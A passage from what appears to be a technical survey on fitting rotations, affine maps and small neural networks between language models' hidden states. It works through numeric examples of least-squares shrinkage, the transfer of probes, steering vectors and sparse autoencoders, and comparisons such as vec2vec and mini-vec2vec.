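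*Linear Cross-Lingual Mapping of Sentence Embeddings* (2023) fits affine maps between one model's sentence vectors in different languages. Without decomposing each matrix, it checks whether the rows are perpendicular and equally long, which is true only of a scaled rotation. Berber deviated by far the most, followed by Esperanto. The paper argues that if a model represents meaning correctly in both languages but in different coordinates, the best linear map must be a rotation, possibly with a scale. On that reasoning, Berber sentences have a differently shaped space, though the deviation could also mean that the model's Berber vectors are unreliable.

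### How noise stretches a map between identical spaces

Suppose two models hold the same two-coordinate signal, with variance 4 on the first axis and 0.25 on the second, and each model adds independent noise of variance 1 to both axes. Hidden states are deterministic given the text, so "noise" here means anything in one model that can't be predicted linearly from the other's hidden state, such as a feature only one model has learned. The two models have the same shape and the same coordinates, so the true rotation is the identity.

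On the first axis, the source has variance $4 + 1 = 5$, and its covariance with the target is 4 because the noise is independent. Least squares divides the covariance by the variance, so it scales this axis by $4/5 = 0.8$. It scales the second axis by $0.25/1.25 = 0.2$. The remaining errors are $5 - 4^2/5 = 1.8$ and $1.25 - 0.25^2/1.25 = 1.2$, which add up to 3.0. With the identity map, the noise of both models gives an error of 2 on each axis, or 4.0 in total.

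| Map | Factors on the two axes | Squared error, out of 6.25 | Output variance on the second axis (target: 1.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity, the true rotation | 1, 1 | 4.0 | 1.25 |
| Identity with the best uniform scale | 0.68, 0.68 | 3.36 | 0.58 |
| Least squares | 0.8, 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.05 |

The singular values of the least-squares map differ by a factor of 4, although the two spaces have the same shape. In general, least squares scales each axis by the signal's share of the source's variance on that axis, so it shrinks an axis more when less of its variance is shared. This is regression to the mean, in which predictions from noisier measurements stay closer to the mean. Ridge regression strengthens the effect. With a penalty of 1 per token, the factors fall to 0.67 and 0.11, and their ratio rises from 4 to 6.

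The map with the smaller squared error may not be the better one for stitching. Least squares shrinks the signal on the second axis to a fifth of its usual strength, so a later layer of the target that relies on this axis will barely respond to it. The identity gives the later layers vectors with the variance they normally receive, but it also passes on all of the source's noise, which those layers may process as signal. Determining which problem is worse requires measuring the next-token loss.

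There is some evidence that the shrinkage does harm in practice. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, the freer maps had lower reconstruction error than the rotation but failed to beat it at matching sentences. In *StateBridge* (2026), language-model agents exchange hidden states instead of text, using a Procrustes rotation. Replacing the rotation with ridge regression lowered the average score over five benchmarks from 82.4% to 74.9%. Nearly all of the loss was in the two programming benchmarks, where scores fell from 75.9% to 61.5% and from 82.3% to 63.6%, while a school science test lost less than a point. The paper attributes the loss to distorted distances between hidden states. A separate step in the method corrects the lengths of the vectors, and the ablation apparently left it in place, so an overall loss of length is an unlikely cause. Uneven shrinkage is a plausible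 one, though the paper doesn't measure it directly.

### The best map back is not the inverse

The noise example is symmetric, so the best map from the target back to the source also multiplies the axes by 0.8 and 0.2. The inverse of the forward map would multiply them by 1.25 and 5. Applying the two best maps in turn multiplies the signal along the axes by 0.64 and 0.04, so the signal on the second axis nearly disappears. Least squares shrinks each map to limit the error from noise in its input, so the return map shrinks the signal again instead of restoring it.

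This gives a way to tell real stretching from shrinkage. If $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ are the standard deviations of an axis in the two models and $\rho$ is the correlation between them, the two least-squares factors are

$$\text{forward} = \rho\,\frac{\sigma_y}{\sigma_x}, \qquad \text{back} = \rho\,\frac{\sigma_x}{\sigma_y}.$$

The product of the forward and backward factors is $\rho^2$, and the square root of their ratio, forward over backward, is $\sigma_y/\sigma_x$, the real stretch. For the earlier noiseless map with factors 2 and 0.5, the backward factors are 0.5 and 2 and both products are 1, so all of the stretching is real. In the noise example both ratios are 1, so none of the stretching is real. With many coordinates, these products are replaced by the eigenvalues of the forward matrix times the backward matrix. These eigenvalues are the squared canonical correlations, meaning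 the squared correlations between the best-matching pairs of directions in the two spaces. Papers that report only the singular values of a forward map leave out the information about the backward map needed to interpret them.

*Offline bilingual word vectors, orthogonal transformations and the inverted softmax* (2017) uses the mismatch to argue for rotations. It scores a pair of words by mapping the source word's vector into the target space and taking its inner product with the target word's vector. The score should be the same when mapping in the other direction, so the map back must be the transpose of the map forward. Mapping there and back should also return the original vector, so the matrix times its transpose is the identity, and the matrix is a rotation. This argument is valid if inner products mean the same thing in both spaces. Two models that store the same features at different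 strengths violate that assumption. A map between them can then stretch the space and still have an exact inverse, which makes it consistent in both directions without being a rotation.

### Maps between a rotation and a free affine map

One can keep real stretching and avoid the shrinkage by whitening both sets of hidden states before fitting a rotation. Whitening multiplies them by the inverse square root of their covariance, which gives every direction variance 1 and removes all correlations between coordinates. Let $C_X$ and $C_Y$ be the two covariance matrices and $C_{XY} = X^\top Y/n$ the covariance between source and target. The decomposition for the whitened states is

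$$C_X^{-1/2}\, C_{XY}\, C_Y^{-1/2} = U\,\mathrm{diag}(\rho_i)\,V^\top,$$

and its singular values $\rho_i$ are the canonical correlations. Whitening, rotating by $UV^\top$ and then restoring the target's covariance gives

$$P_{\text{white}} = C_X^{-1/2}\, UV^\top\, C_Y^{1/2}.$$

Writing the least-squares solution $C_X^{-1}C_{XY}$ in the same terms gives

$$P_{\text{LS}} = C_X^{-1/2}\, U\,\mathrm{diag}(\rho_i)\,V^\top\, C_Y^{1/2}.$$

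The two maps differ only in the factors $\rho_i$, which contain all the shrinkage. *On Affine Homotopy between Language Encoders* (2024) derives the same link in the opposite direction, by showing that canonical correlation analysis, the standard method for finding the $\rho_i$, is the Procrustes problem on whitened data.

The whitened rotation is correct on both worked examples, returning the factors 2 and 0.5 for the noiseless stretch and the identity for the noisy models. Its output always has the target's covariance, and fitting it from target to source gives its exact inverse. It does poorly in directions that the models hardly share, where $\rho_i$ is near zero. Least squares outputs almost nothing in these directions, but the whitened map outputs variation of the target's usual size that is unrelated to what the target would have computed. The squared error in such a direction is up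 to twice the target's variance, and the source direction used is largely arbitrary.

A low-rank map drops those directions. *Offline bilingual word vectors* does this by discarding the pairs of singular vectors with the smallest singular values, which leaves a rotation between two smaller subspaces. A map of rank $k$ between two spaces of width $d$ has $k(2d-k)$ free parameters. At width 4,096 and rank 256, that is about 2 million, compared with 16.8 million for a full matrix. Squared error is a poor measure of which directions are safe to drop. In the noise example, removing the second axis from the least-squares map raises the error only from 3.0 to 3.05, even if the target's later layers depend on that axis.

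Other methods replace the hard constraint with a penalty. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) compares rotations, rotations with a scale, invertible affine maps and free affine maps. It keeps the affine maps invertible by penalizing singular values below 0.001, which prevents almost total flattening but would permit a factor of 0.2. When it trains stitching layers, it also enforces the rotation constraint only by a penalty on $\|Q^\top Q - I\|_F^2$, so these "orthogonal" layers are only approximately rotations. Another possibility is to penalize $\|P - W\|_F^2$, where $W$ is the Procrustes rotation. The solution,

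$$(X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}(X^\top Y + \lambda W),$$

moves from least squares to the rotation as $\lambda$ grows, which ordinary ridge doesn't do.

Chen and colleagues train a map $T_\uparrow$ from the smaller model to the larger one and a map $T_\downarrow$ back, and penalize them for failing to invert each other. With $x$ and $y$ the two models' hidden states for a token, the loss is

$$\|T_\uparrow(x) - y\|^2 + \|T_\downarrow(y) - x\|^2 + \alpha\|T_\downarrow(T_\uparrow(x)) - x\|^2 + \alpha\|T_\uparrow(T_\downarrow(y)) - y\|^2,$$

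averaged over tokens and coordinates. It has no simple closed-form solution, so they use gradient descent, with two passes over 180,000 web texts. They tried several values of $\alpha$, compared the next-token losses of the resulting stitched models, and settled on 1.

Chen and colleagues introduced the penalty to make the maps nearly invertible, but it also counteracts shrinkage. Minimizing this loss with $\alpha = 1$ in the noise example gives factors of about 0.96 and 0.79 in both directions, instead of 0.8 and 0.2. The forward error rises from 3.0 to about 3.6, still below the 4.0 of the identity. The reduced shrinkage may partly explain why they found that the penalty improved their stitched models, although they don't offer that explanation. With unequal widths, $T_\downarrow(T_\uparrow(x))$ can equal $x$ exactly, but $T_\uparrow(T_\downarrow(y))$ can't equal $y$ in general, because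 $T_\downarrow$ maps $y$ into a narrower space. Accordingly, round trips from the smaller model raised its loss by less than 1%, and those from the larger model by up to 13%.

### Directions, probes and steering vectors

Much interpretability research assumes that a model represents a concept, such as the language of a text, as a direction in the residual stream. Affine maps are useful here because they carry directions to directions. If a source hidden state moves from $h$ to $h + \delta$, its image moves by

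$$(h + \delta)P + b - (hP + b) = \delta P.$$

The shift cancels and $h$ drops out, so a given displacement of the source always produces the same displacement of the target. Under a nonlinear map, the target displacement would depend on $h$, and one source direction might map to a different target direction for each token.

Researchers use directions in two ways, and the rules for transferring them differ. A steering vector is a displacement that one adds to the hidden state to change the model's behaviour, so it becomes $\delta P_\uparrow$ in the target. A probe $w$ is a vector whose inner product with the hidden state scores how strongly a concept is present. To apply it to a target state $h_B$, one first maps the state back to the source:

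$$(h_B P_\downarrow + b_\downarrow)\,w^\top = h_B\,(wP_\downarrow^\top)^\top + b_\downarrow w^\top.$$

The last term is a constant, so the probe in the target is $wP_\downarrow^\top$. Under a rotation $Q$, the map back is $Q^\top$, so both rules give the same vector. Under the noiseless stretch, the direction $(1,1)$ becomes $(2, 0.5)$ as a steering vector and $(0.5, 2)$ as a probe, which are 62 degrees apart.

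Sadeghi and Becker use the same transfer rules as Chen and colleagues, but they also tested transferring probes with the rule meant for steering vectors. A probe correctly transferred into Gemma kept 86% to 91% of the above-chance performance of Gemma's own probe. With the steering-vector rule, it kept at most 17%, and in one case did slightly worse than chance. The wrong rule reduced performance much less when the target was a model other than Gemma.

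### Carrying a sparse autoencoder to another model

The same algebra carries over a whole dictionary of directions at once. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks a hidden state into a few active features out of a very large number, often tens of thousands. For a hidden state $x$ of width $d_A$, it computes

$$f(x) = \sigma(xW_e + b_e), \qquad \mathrm{SAE}(x) = f(x)W_d + b_d.$$

Each column of the encoder matrix $W_e$ acts as a probe for a different feature, and the nonlinear function $\sigma$ sets most of the results to zero. Each row of the decoder matrix $W_d$ is the direction for one feature, which the autoencoder adds to its output in proportion to that feature's activity. Training makes the output close to $x$ while keeping few features active.

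Chen and colleagues apply an autoencoder trained on the smaller model $A$ to the larger model $B$ by mapping $B$'s hidden state down, running the autoencoder, and mapping the result up again:

$$\begin{aligned}
T_\uparrow(\mathrm{SAE}(T_\downarrow(h_B))) &= \big(\sigma\big((h_B P_\downarrow + b_\downarrow)W_e + b_e\big)W_d + b_d\big)P_\uparrow + b_\uparrow \\
&= \sigma\big(h_B\,[P_\downarrow W_e] + [b_\downarrow W_e + b_e]\big)\,[W_d P_\uparrow] + [b_d P_\uparrow + b_\uparrow].
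\end{aligned}$$

The second line is a sparse autoencoder on $B$, with the bracketed terms as its four sets of weights. The function $\sigma$ stays in the same place, so each feature of the old autoencoder has exactly one counterpart in the new one. The encoder columns transform by the rule for probes, and the decoder rows by the rule for steering vectors. The terms could not be regrouped this way if there were a nonlinear step between the hidden state and $W_e$. Chen and colleagues had a similar problem with publicly released autoencoders for GPT-2, which normalize their input first, so they trained their own.

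The new encoder matrix $P_\downarrow W_e$ and decoder matrix $W_d P_\uparrow$ each have rank at most $d_A$, because both products pass through $d_A$ dimensions. Features transferred from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium can therefore detect and write to only 768 of the 1,024 dimensions, however many features there are. For this pair, the share of variance the autoencoder failed to reconstruct rose from 11% to 39%. It rose from 17% to 52% for the Pythia pair and from 21% to 42% for the Gemma pair.

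Chen and colleagues give the rank limit as a partial explanation. Imperfect maps probably also contribute a good deal, since the dimensions left out could in principle be the ones with the least variance. The transferred autoencoder did much better as a starting point for further training. For the larger Pythia model, it reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less computation than training from scratch. This comparison includes the computation for the maps but not for the smaller model's autoencoder.

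### Affine homotopy

Finite samples and squared errors leave open what it would mean for two models to be affinely equivalent. *On Affine Homotopy between Language Encoders* gives a definition. An encoder, in its terms, is any function from texts to vectors, and the distance between encoders $f$ and $g$ is

$$d(f, g) = \inf_{\psi}\ \sup_{t}\ \|f(t) - \psi(g(t))\|,$$

where $\psi$ ranges over the invertible affine maps and $t$ over all possible texts. In words, one transforms $g$ to be as close to $f$ as possible and takes the error on the worst text. Allowing transformations of both encoders would make the measure useless, because shrinking both towards a single point would make the distance between any two bounded encoders zero.

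The distance is asymmetric. Suppose $g$ is a copy of $f$ with one dimension deleted. Invertible maps can shrink that dimension until $f$ matches $g$ with arbitrarily small error, so $d(g, f) = 0$. No affine map can restore the deleted dimension, so $d(f, g)$ is positive. The paper proves that if $d(f, g) = 0$, the rank of $f$, the number of dimensions its vectors span, is no greater than that of $g$. If the distance is zero and the ranks are equal, some invertible affine map carries $g$ exactly onto $f$, and the two encoders are equivalent in both directions. Zero distance therefore orders encoders, with the more informative ones above those derived from them. Restricting $\psi$ to rotations with a shift removes the asymmetry, since reversing a rotation leaves every error the same.

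Affine closeness also limits how differently two encoders can perform. Take any classifier that multiplies the vectors of $f$ by a matrix $E$, adds a constant and applies softmax. Some classifier of the same form on $g$ then gives probabilities that differ from the first one's by at most

$$c\,\|E\|\,d(f, g),$$

where $c$ is a constant that depends on the softmax. The unembedding of a language model is such a classifier, so the bound covers a join immediately before the unembedding. It doesn't cover earlier joins, which have nonlinear layers above them. The paper also states a bound for all classifiers at once, but this is informative only if the distance is exactly zero, because enlarging $E$ enlarges the mismatch without limit.

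In the paper's experiments, the researchers fitted affine maps between ELECTRA, RoBERTa and 25 copies of BERT trained from different random seeds. Some encoders were easier to map to than others, almost regardless of the source. Encoders of lower rank tended to be easier targets on three of the datasets, with rank correlations of 0.31 to 0.61, but rank made no significant difference to how well an encoder served as the source. When the researchers reduced the ranks artificially, the distances were mostly symmetric, so rank is at best part of the explanation. Scale may be another part, because the distance is in the units of $f$. Halving all of an encoder's vectors therefore halves the distance when mapping to it, without changing its information.

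No two of these encoders were related by an exact affine map. The definition doesn't require affine maps, and the paper notes that $\psi$ could range over small neural networks instead.

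## Small neural networks and autoencoders as connectors

An affine map applies the same matrix to every hidden state. If the relation between two models' hidden states is nonlinear, a matrix that fits one region of the source space is wrong for another. A small neural network can fit a nonlinear relation, but it needs more data, its training can fail, and the simple rules for transferring probes and steering vectors no longer apply.

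### Networks with one hidden layer

The simplest nonlinear connector is

$$T(h) = \mathrm{ReLU}(hW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2,$$

where ReLU replaces every negative entry with zero. The number of columns of $W_1$ is the hidden width, $m$. Each of the $m$ hidden units takes the inner product of the hidden state with its own column of $W_1$ and adds a constant. If the result is positive, the unit adds its own row of $W_2$ to the output in proportion. Otherwise it contributes nothing. The points at which units switch on or off divide the source space into regions, and inside any one region $T$ is an ordinary affine map. The whole map is like a sheet of paper with many straight folds.

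A common variant adds the network to an affine map as a correction:

$$T(h) = hP + b + \mathrm{ReLU}(hW_1 + b_1)\,W_2.$$

If $P$ and $b$ are set to the least-squares solution and $W_2$ to 0, training begins at the best affine map. Any further drop in squared error on the same data must then come from the nonlinear part. *BridgeKV* (Behnam, Sanyal and colleagues, 2026) uses a connector of this form, with a normalization step in front and a least-squares start. In this system, a large model processes the prompt and a smaller one generates the answer. The connector translates keys and values, the vectors that attention layers store for every earlier token, rather than the residual stream.

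### A target coordinate that no affine map recovers

The earlier two-coordinate example had independent source coordinates $x_1$ and $x_2$ with variance 1, and the target $(2x_1,\ 0.5x_2)$. We now add a third independent source coordinate $x_3$, make all three standard normal, and give the target a third coordinate, $x_1^2 - 1$. This new target coordinate has mean 0 and variance $E[x_1^4] - 1 = 3 - 1 = 2$, so the target's total variance is now 6.25.

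The covariance between $x_1$ and the new coordinate is $E[x_1^3] - E[x_1]$, which is zero because positive and negative values of $x_1$ cancel. The covariances with $x_2$ and $x_3$ are zero because these are independent of $x_1$. Least squares uses only covariances, so its best prediction for the new coordinate is a constant 0, although $x_1$ determines it completely.

| Map | Best version | Squared error left, out of 6.25 |
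|---|---|---|
| Rotation | $(x_1,\ x_2,\ x_3)$ | 4.25 |
| Rotation with uniform scale | $(0.83x_1,\ 0.83x_2,\ 0.83x_3)$ | 4.17 |
| Affine | $(2x_1,\ 0.5x_2,\ 0)$ | 2 |
| Nonlinear | $(2x_1,\ 0.5x_2,\ x_1^2 - 1)$ | 0 |

The rotation does worse on the third coordinate than a constant would, with an error of 3 instead of 2. It can't discard $x_3$, so it puts $x_3$ on the third axis, where $x_3$ doesn't help predict the target.

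A ReLU network can only approximate the parabola, but it needs few units to do so. Two of them, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1)$, add up to $|x_1|$, and the prediction $2.2|x_1| - 1.75$ recovers 88% of the variance of the third coordinate. More units add more folds and bring the error closer to zero.

The nonlinear map has an advantage in only one direction. From target to source, an affine map recovers $x_1$ and $x_2$ exactly, and no map can recover $x_3$ because the target doesn't contain it. So a network may beat an affine map from model A to model B but not from B to A.

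### Where curved terms could come from

Normalization may be one reason to need a nonlinear map. Each layer's input is normalized, so a feature's effect on the layer depends on the length of the whole hidden-state vector. Suppose that one model's stream has a large component whose size varies from token to token, and the other model's doesn't. In the first model, normalization then weakens every other feature by a varying amount, and the layers' outputs vary with it. To match the two models, a map has to multiply by a factor that depends on the hidden state, which an affine map can't do.

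Circular features are another example. A model might place the days of the week around a circle, storing $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$ for a day at angle $\theta$. If the other model has the same circle, an affine map is enough, because it can carry circles to circles or ellipses. But the other model might also store $\cos 2\theta$, which equals $2\cos^2\theta - 1$. This is a quadratic term like $x_1^2 - 1$, and it is uncorrelated with both source coordinates if all days are equally common.

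The third possibility is that one model has simply got further with its computation. If the target model has already combined two features into a third by the join, say "this word is *May*" and "this passage is about people", while the source will only do so in its next layer, then the target holds a nonlinear function of what the source holds. A connector that supplies the missing feature is doing a layer's work rather than translating. This could easily happen, since joining layers of equal depth doesn't guarantee that they have reached the same stage. Kotama and colleagues fitted linear maps between all pairs of layers of their two models, and for only 3 of 32 layers was the layer with the same number the best match. (They measured this on the fitting data, which flatters every pair.)

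Sometimes one can remove the nonlinearity by hand. Llama models rotate each key by angles that depend on the token's position, so the relation between two models' stored keys changes along the text. Behnam and colleagues undo the large model's rotation before applying their map, then apply the small model's rotation, so one map works at every position.

### Parameters, data and failed fits

The maps have the following numbers of free parameters at GPT-2 small's width of 768. The count for the rotation excludes the shift, which would add 768 parameters.

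| Map | Free parameters | Added error on new text after fitting on 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 294,528 | 4% |
| Affine | 590,592 | 8% |
| Network of hidden width 768 | 1,181,184 | 15% |

The last column uses the standard rule of thumb that fitting $p$ parameters on $n$ tokens adds about $p/(nd)$ times the unpredictable variance to the squared error on new text from the same source. After 10,000 tokens, the network has to reduce the underlying error by about 7% to match the affine map. After a million tokens, the penalties are all below 0.2%, so the parameter count hardly matters. The rule assumes independent tokens, but neighbouring tokens are far from independent, so real fits need more data than it suggests. It also doesn't cover a change of subject matter, where a flexible map may be inaccurate on activations unlike those it was fitted on.

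A network of this size can reproduce any affine map on a finite set of hidden states. If $W_1$ is the identity and the same large constant is added to every hidden unit, none of them goes negative, so ReLU has no effect, and $W_2 = P$ with a suitable $b_2$ gives $hP + b$. The best network's squared error on the fitting data therefore can't be higher than the best affine map's. If a trained network has a higher error there than the affine map, training has failed to find good weights. If its error is lower on the fitting data but higher on new text, it has overfitted. Neither result shows that the relation between the models is linear, and readers can't tell the two apart if a paper reports only test error.

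This argument may not hold for narrower networks. A network with 256 hidden units and no affine path around them can produce outputs in at most 256 dimensions, so a full affine map may do better for that reason alone.

### Autoencoder connectors

An autoencoder normally compresses a vector into a short code and then reconstructs the same vector from it. In a connector, the encoder reads the source's hidden state and the decoder produces the target's:

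$$z = E(h), \qquad T(h) = D(z),$$

where the code $z$ has only $k$ coordinates, with $k$ well below $d$. (The code of a sparse autoencoder, by contrast, is much wider than the hidden state.) A narrow code limits how much can pass from one model to the other, which may be useful if they share only part of what they represent.

If the encoder and decoder are both linear, the connector after centring is $h \mapsto hED$, where $E$ is a $d \times k$ matrix and $D$ is a $k \times d$ matrix. The product $ED$ has rank at most $k$, and every $d \times d$ matrix of rank at most $k$ can be factored this way. Training the autoencoder by squared error is therefore least squares with a limit on the rank, which statisticians call reduced-rank regression.

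It has an exact solution. Let $P$ be the ordinary least-squares matrix. Its errors are uncorrelated with every source coordinate, so the total error splits into two parts:

$$\|XED - Y\|_F^2 = \|XP - Y\|_F^2 + \|XED - XP\|_F^2.$$

Only the second part depends on the autoencoder. It is smallest when $XED$ is the best rank-$k$ approximation to the predictions $XP$, and one obtains this by projecting them onto the $k$ axes along which they vary most. With those axes as the columns of $V_k$, the solution is

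$$E = PV_k, \qquad D = V_k^\top.$$

A linear autoencoder computes the ordinary affine prediction and keeps only its $k$ strongest directions. The code's individual coordinates have no meaning, because replacing the encoder $E$ with $EA$ and the decoder $D$ with $A^{-1}D$ gives the same map for any invertible matrix $A$.

In the three-coordinate example with a one-number code, the best linear autoencoder keeps $2x_1$ and leaves an error of 2.25. A nonlinear autoencoder can also use $x_1$ as its code, but its decoder can output both $2x_1$ and $x_1^2 - 1$, which leaves only the 0.25 from the second coordinate. Its outputs lie along a curve instead of a straight line.

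Some connectors have the same encoder-decoder layout without the narrow code. Kotama and colleagues give each of their two models, RWKV and Pythia, an encoder into a common space and a decoder out of it, but that space has 4,096 coordinates, as many as the residual stream. To map from RWKV to Pythia, they use RWKV's encoder and Pythia's decoder. This saves effort when there are many models, because ten models need ten encoders and ten decoders instead of 90 separate maps.

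### A direction no longer has one image

For a small displacement $\delta$ of the source state, a nonlinear map gives approximately

$$T(h + \delta) \approx T(h) + \delta J(h),$$

where $J(h)$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of $T$ at $h$. For the one-hidden-layer network it is $W_1\,\mathrm{diag}(a)\,W_2$, where $a$ has a 1 for every active hidden unit and a 0 for the rest. It changes whenever a unit switches on or off. An affine map has the same Jacobian everywhere, namely $P$.

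In the example, a small step along $x_1$ moves the target in the direction $(2,\ 0,\ 2x_1)$. This is $(2, 0, 2)$ for a token with $x_1 = 1$ and $(2, 0, -2)$ for a token with $x_1 = -1$. These two directions are at right angles, although both come from the same source direction. The average over all tokens is $(2, 0, 0)$, the same as for the affine map. One could use this average as a steering vector in the target, but it omits the $2x_1$ component, which comes from the nonlinear term that made the network better than the affine map.

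The change in the target is also no longer proportional to the size of the step. Starting from $x_1 = 0$, a step of 1 moves the target by $(2, 0, 1)$ and a step of 2 moves it by $(4, 0, 4)$. Doubling the strength of a source steering vector therefore changes both the direction and the size of its effect.

Probes have the same problem. A linear probe on the source, applied after a nonlinear map back from the target, is a nonlinear function of the target's hidden state, so no vector in the target can serve as the transferred probe. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), an earlier version of the paper by Chen and colleagues, refers to preserving both models' hypothesis classes, which here are the sets of functions that a probe may compute. An affine map turns every linear probe into another linear probe.

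### Why the connector can't replace attention

All these connectors treat each token separately. If the join comes directly after the source's embedding step, the hidden state for "bank" is the same vector in "river bank" and "savings bank", so any function of that vector gives the same output for both. If the target's hidden states at the join already differ between the two phrases, a connector minimizes squared error by outputting their average. In general, the squared error of any such map is at least the variance of the target state that remains once the source state is known, however wide the network is.

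A connector can stand in for the feedforward part of a missing layer, but it can't gather information that the source's attention left at another token. It can use the context that the source's attention has already brought into each token's hidden state, and after a few layers there is some. The target's later layers can also attend to the mapped states of earlier tokens, so the stitched model may recover some of the missing information.

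A connector could instead mix tokens. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) tries this by using one of the source model's own layers as the connector and adjusting it with LoRA, which trains only small low-rank changes to the existing weights. It compares this connector with a linear layer and a small network, both of which work on each token alone. The small network generally did best, ahead of the linear layer, and often beat the LoRA connector even though the LoRA connector can mix tokens. The paper suggests that perfectly imitating the target's features may be undesirable because the source could then contribute nothing of its own. A more ordinary explanation is that low-rank changes to a particular layer can't produce every function that a freely trained network can, so the LoRA connector's lower scores needn't mean that mixing tokens is unhelpful.

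### Comparisons with linear maps

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents vec2vec, probably the most ambitious nonlinear translator of this kind. It translates text embeddings, single vectors that each represent a whole passage, rather than residual streams. It is trained without paired data: the two embedding models' vectors come from different texts, so training has to find which regions of the two spaces correspond.

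Each model has an input adapter and an output adapter, with a shared network between them, all built from small networks with residual connections. Training combines four aims:

- A second network, the discriminator, tries to tell translated vectors from real ones, and the translator learns to fool it.
- A vector that passes into the common space and back to its own model should return unchanged.
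- So should a vector translated to the other model and back.
- The inner products between translated vectors should be consistent with those in the target space.

The last of these pushes the network towards preserving geometry, as a rotation does.

Jha and colleagues tested their translator on every ordered pair of five text models by checking how often the nearest of 8,192 target vectors was the right one. Accuracy ranged from 82% to 100%. In six of the 20 cases, between models that share the BERT architecture, untranslated vectors already scored 99% or more, so the evidence that the translator works comes from the other 14, where untranslated vectors scored about 0%. The translator was much less reliable on unfamiliar text. For one pair, accuracy fell from 95% on the encyclopedia-based questions used in training to 8% on medical records.

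In the ablation, removing parts of the training objective one at a time reduced accuracy on the tested pair from 91% to zero in every case. The ablation didn't test a linear translator, so it shows that this network needs all of its training signals, but not that the translation has to be nonlinear.

*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) supplies the missing comparison. The method groups each model's vectors into clusters, then matches clusters across models by comparing how similar each cluster is to the others in its own model. It uses these matches to pair up vectors roughly, fits a Procrustes rotation, and then alternates between finding new pairs with the current map and refitting it. The final matrix is only approximately a rotation because the method averages successive rotations. On the same 14 model pairs, mini-vec2vec found the right vector 96% to 100% of the time. It improved vec2vec's two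 weakest results from 82% to 96% and from 84% to 98%, and was clearly worse on only one pair (96% against 100%). A run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor and used 60,000 texts, compared with one to seven days on a GPU and two million texts for vec2vec.

Dar compared his results with the published figures instead of running both methods side by side, but the differences are too large for this to matter much. A network that contains affine maps as a special case shouldn't score 14 percentage points below one, so vec2vec probably has a fitting problem. Its variation across seeds also suggests this. When Jha and colleagues trained the same translator between unrelated models from 15 random starting points, only three runs reached 80% accuracy within the allotted time.

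This doesn't show that the relation between these spaces is a rotation. Retrieval accuracy is close to its maximum, and a map can find the right neighbour while missing much of the target vector. After subtracting the mean, the average cosine between Dar's mapped vectors and their true partners was only 0.49 to 0.60 on these pairs. Even with the best rescaling, a cosine of 0.55 leaves about 70% of the squared length unexplained. Some of that could come from a nonlinear relation between the spaces, and some could be information that only one model has.

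Kotama and colleagues compare nonlinear and affine maps more directly, on residual streams. On new text from the same collection, their nonlinear connector explained 55.8% of the variance of Pythia's hidden states, given RWKV's, while an affine map fitted by ridge regression explained 48.7%. For predicting RWKV's hidden states from Pythia's, the figures were 57.6% and 53.5%. The affine map thus explained 87% and 93% as much variance as the nonlinear connector.

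Even these modest gains may overstate how nonlinear the relationship between the residual streams is. The affine maps were fitted on 50,400 tokens, with 4,097 unknowns per target coordinate, while the network trained on about 232,000 token positions. By the rule of thumb above, sampling error would lower the affine maps' scores by 3.5 to 4 percentage points, which is more than half of the first gain and most of the second. The ridge penalty reduces that loss by an unknown amount. The network had a disadvantage too, because it had to serve all 32 layers while each affine map served one. It is therefore unclear how much a nonlinear map would add with equal data and a separate fit for every layer.

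The effect varied much more on multiple-choice science questions. From RWKV to Pythia, replacing the network with an affine map lowered accuracy by 8 to 23 points. From Pythia to RWKV, the two differed by at most 3.4 points in all eight comparisons, and the affine map sometimes scored higher. The affine map from Pythia to RWKV also predicted Wikipedia text better than the network, but Kotama and colleagues had refitted the map on that text, while the network hadn't seen it in training.

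Nonlinearity is only one possible reason for the large differences from RWKV to Pythia. The network learns to reconstruct each model's own hidden states from the common space, and a separate loss term pulls the two models' codes together. Because it never trains on cross-model prediction error, it may avoid some of the shrinkage that least squares causes. A linear connector trained in the same way would separate the two explanations, but Kotama and colleagues didn't train one.

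Switching off the nonlinear branches of the trained network lowered accuracy by 11 to 40 points in both directions. The remaining matrices had trained together with those branches and depended on them, so the drop doesn't prove that nonlinearity is essential. When mapping from Pythia to RWKV, a freshly fitted affine map does about as well as the full network.

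## How much next-token loss each kind of map leaves

Chen and colleagues measured loss gaps of 0.21 to 0.92 nats for affine maps. There is much less evidence on other maps, and none of the studies described so far reports the next-token loss of a rotation, an affine map and a nonlinear map at the same join. The affine results give rough limits on how much a nonlinear map could improve the loss. Interpreting any of these losses requires knowing whether the map was trained by activation matching or on the task loss.

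### Where the two training objectives agree

Let $y$ be the target's own hidden state for a token, and $e = T(h) - y$ the error that the map leaves there. If the errors are small, the loss gap is approximately

$$G(T) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,E\big[e H e^\top\big],$$

where the matrix $H$ describes how strongly the target's predictions react to a change in each direction. The full expansion also has a term proportional to $e$. It averages out to zero if the target's probabilities are well calibrated, because no small shift of the hidden state would then improve the predictions on average. (Errors at earlier tokens also matter, through attention, but the formula leaves them out.) Activation matching minimizes $E[ee^\top]$ instead, which treats all directions as equally important.

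One might therefore worry that activation matching spends its accuracy on high-variance directions that the target's later layers hardly use. For a free affine map this worry is mostly unfounded. If $H$ is the same for every token, the affine map with the lowest weighted error satisfies

$$X^\top (XP - Y)H = 0.$$

The ordinary least-squares solution makes $X^\top(XP - Y)$ zero, so it satisfies this equation for any $H$. Every target coordinate has its own column of $P$, so fitting one coordinate better does not worsen the fit to the others.

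A rotation has to compromise between directions. Suppose the source has two independent coordinates $x_1$ and $x_2$, each with variance 1, the target is $(3x_1,\ 0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2)$, and the later layers use only the target's second coordinate. No rotation fits both target coordinates, because the best angle is 0° for the first and 37° for the second.

| Map | Error on the large, unused coordinate | Error on the small, used coordinate | Total |
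|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 9°, the best in squared error | 4.07 | 0.23 | 4.31 |
| Rotation by 37°, the best for the loss | 5.20 | 0 | 5.20 |
| Affine, under either objective | 0 | 0 | 0 |

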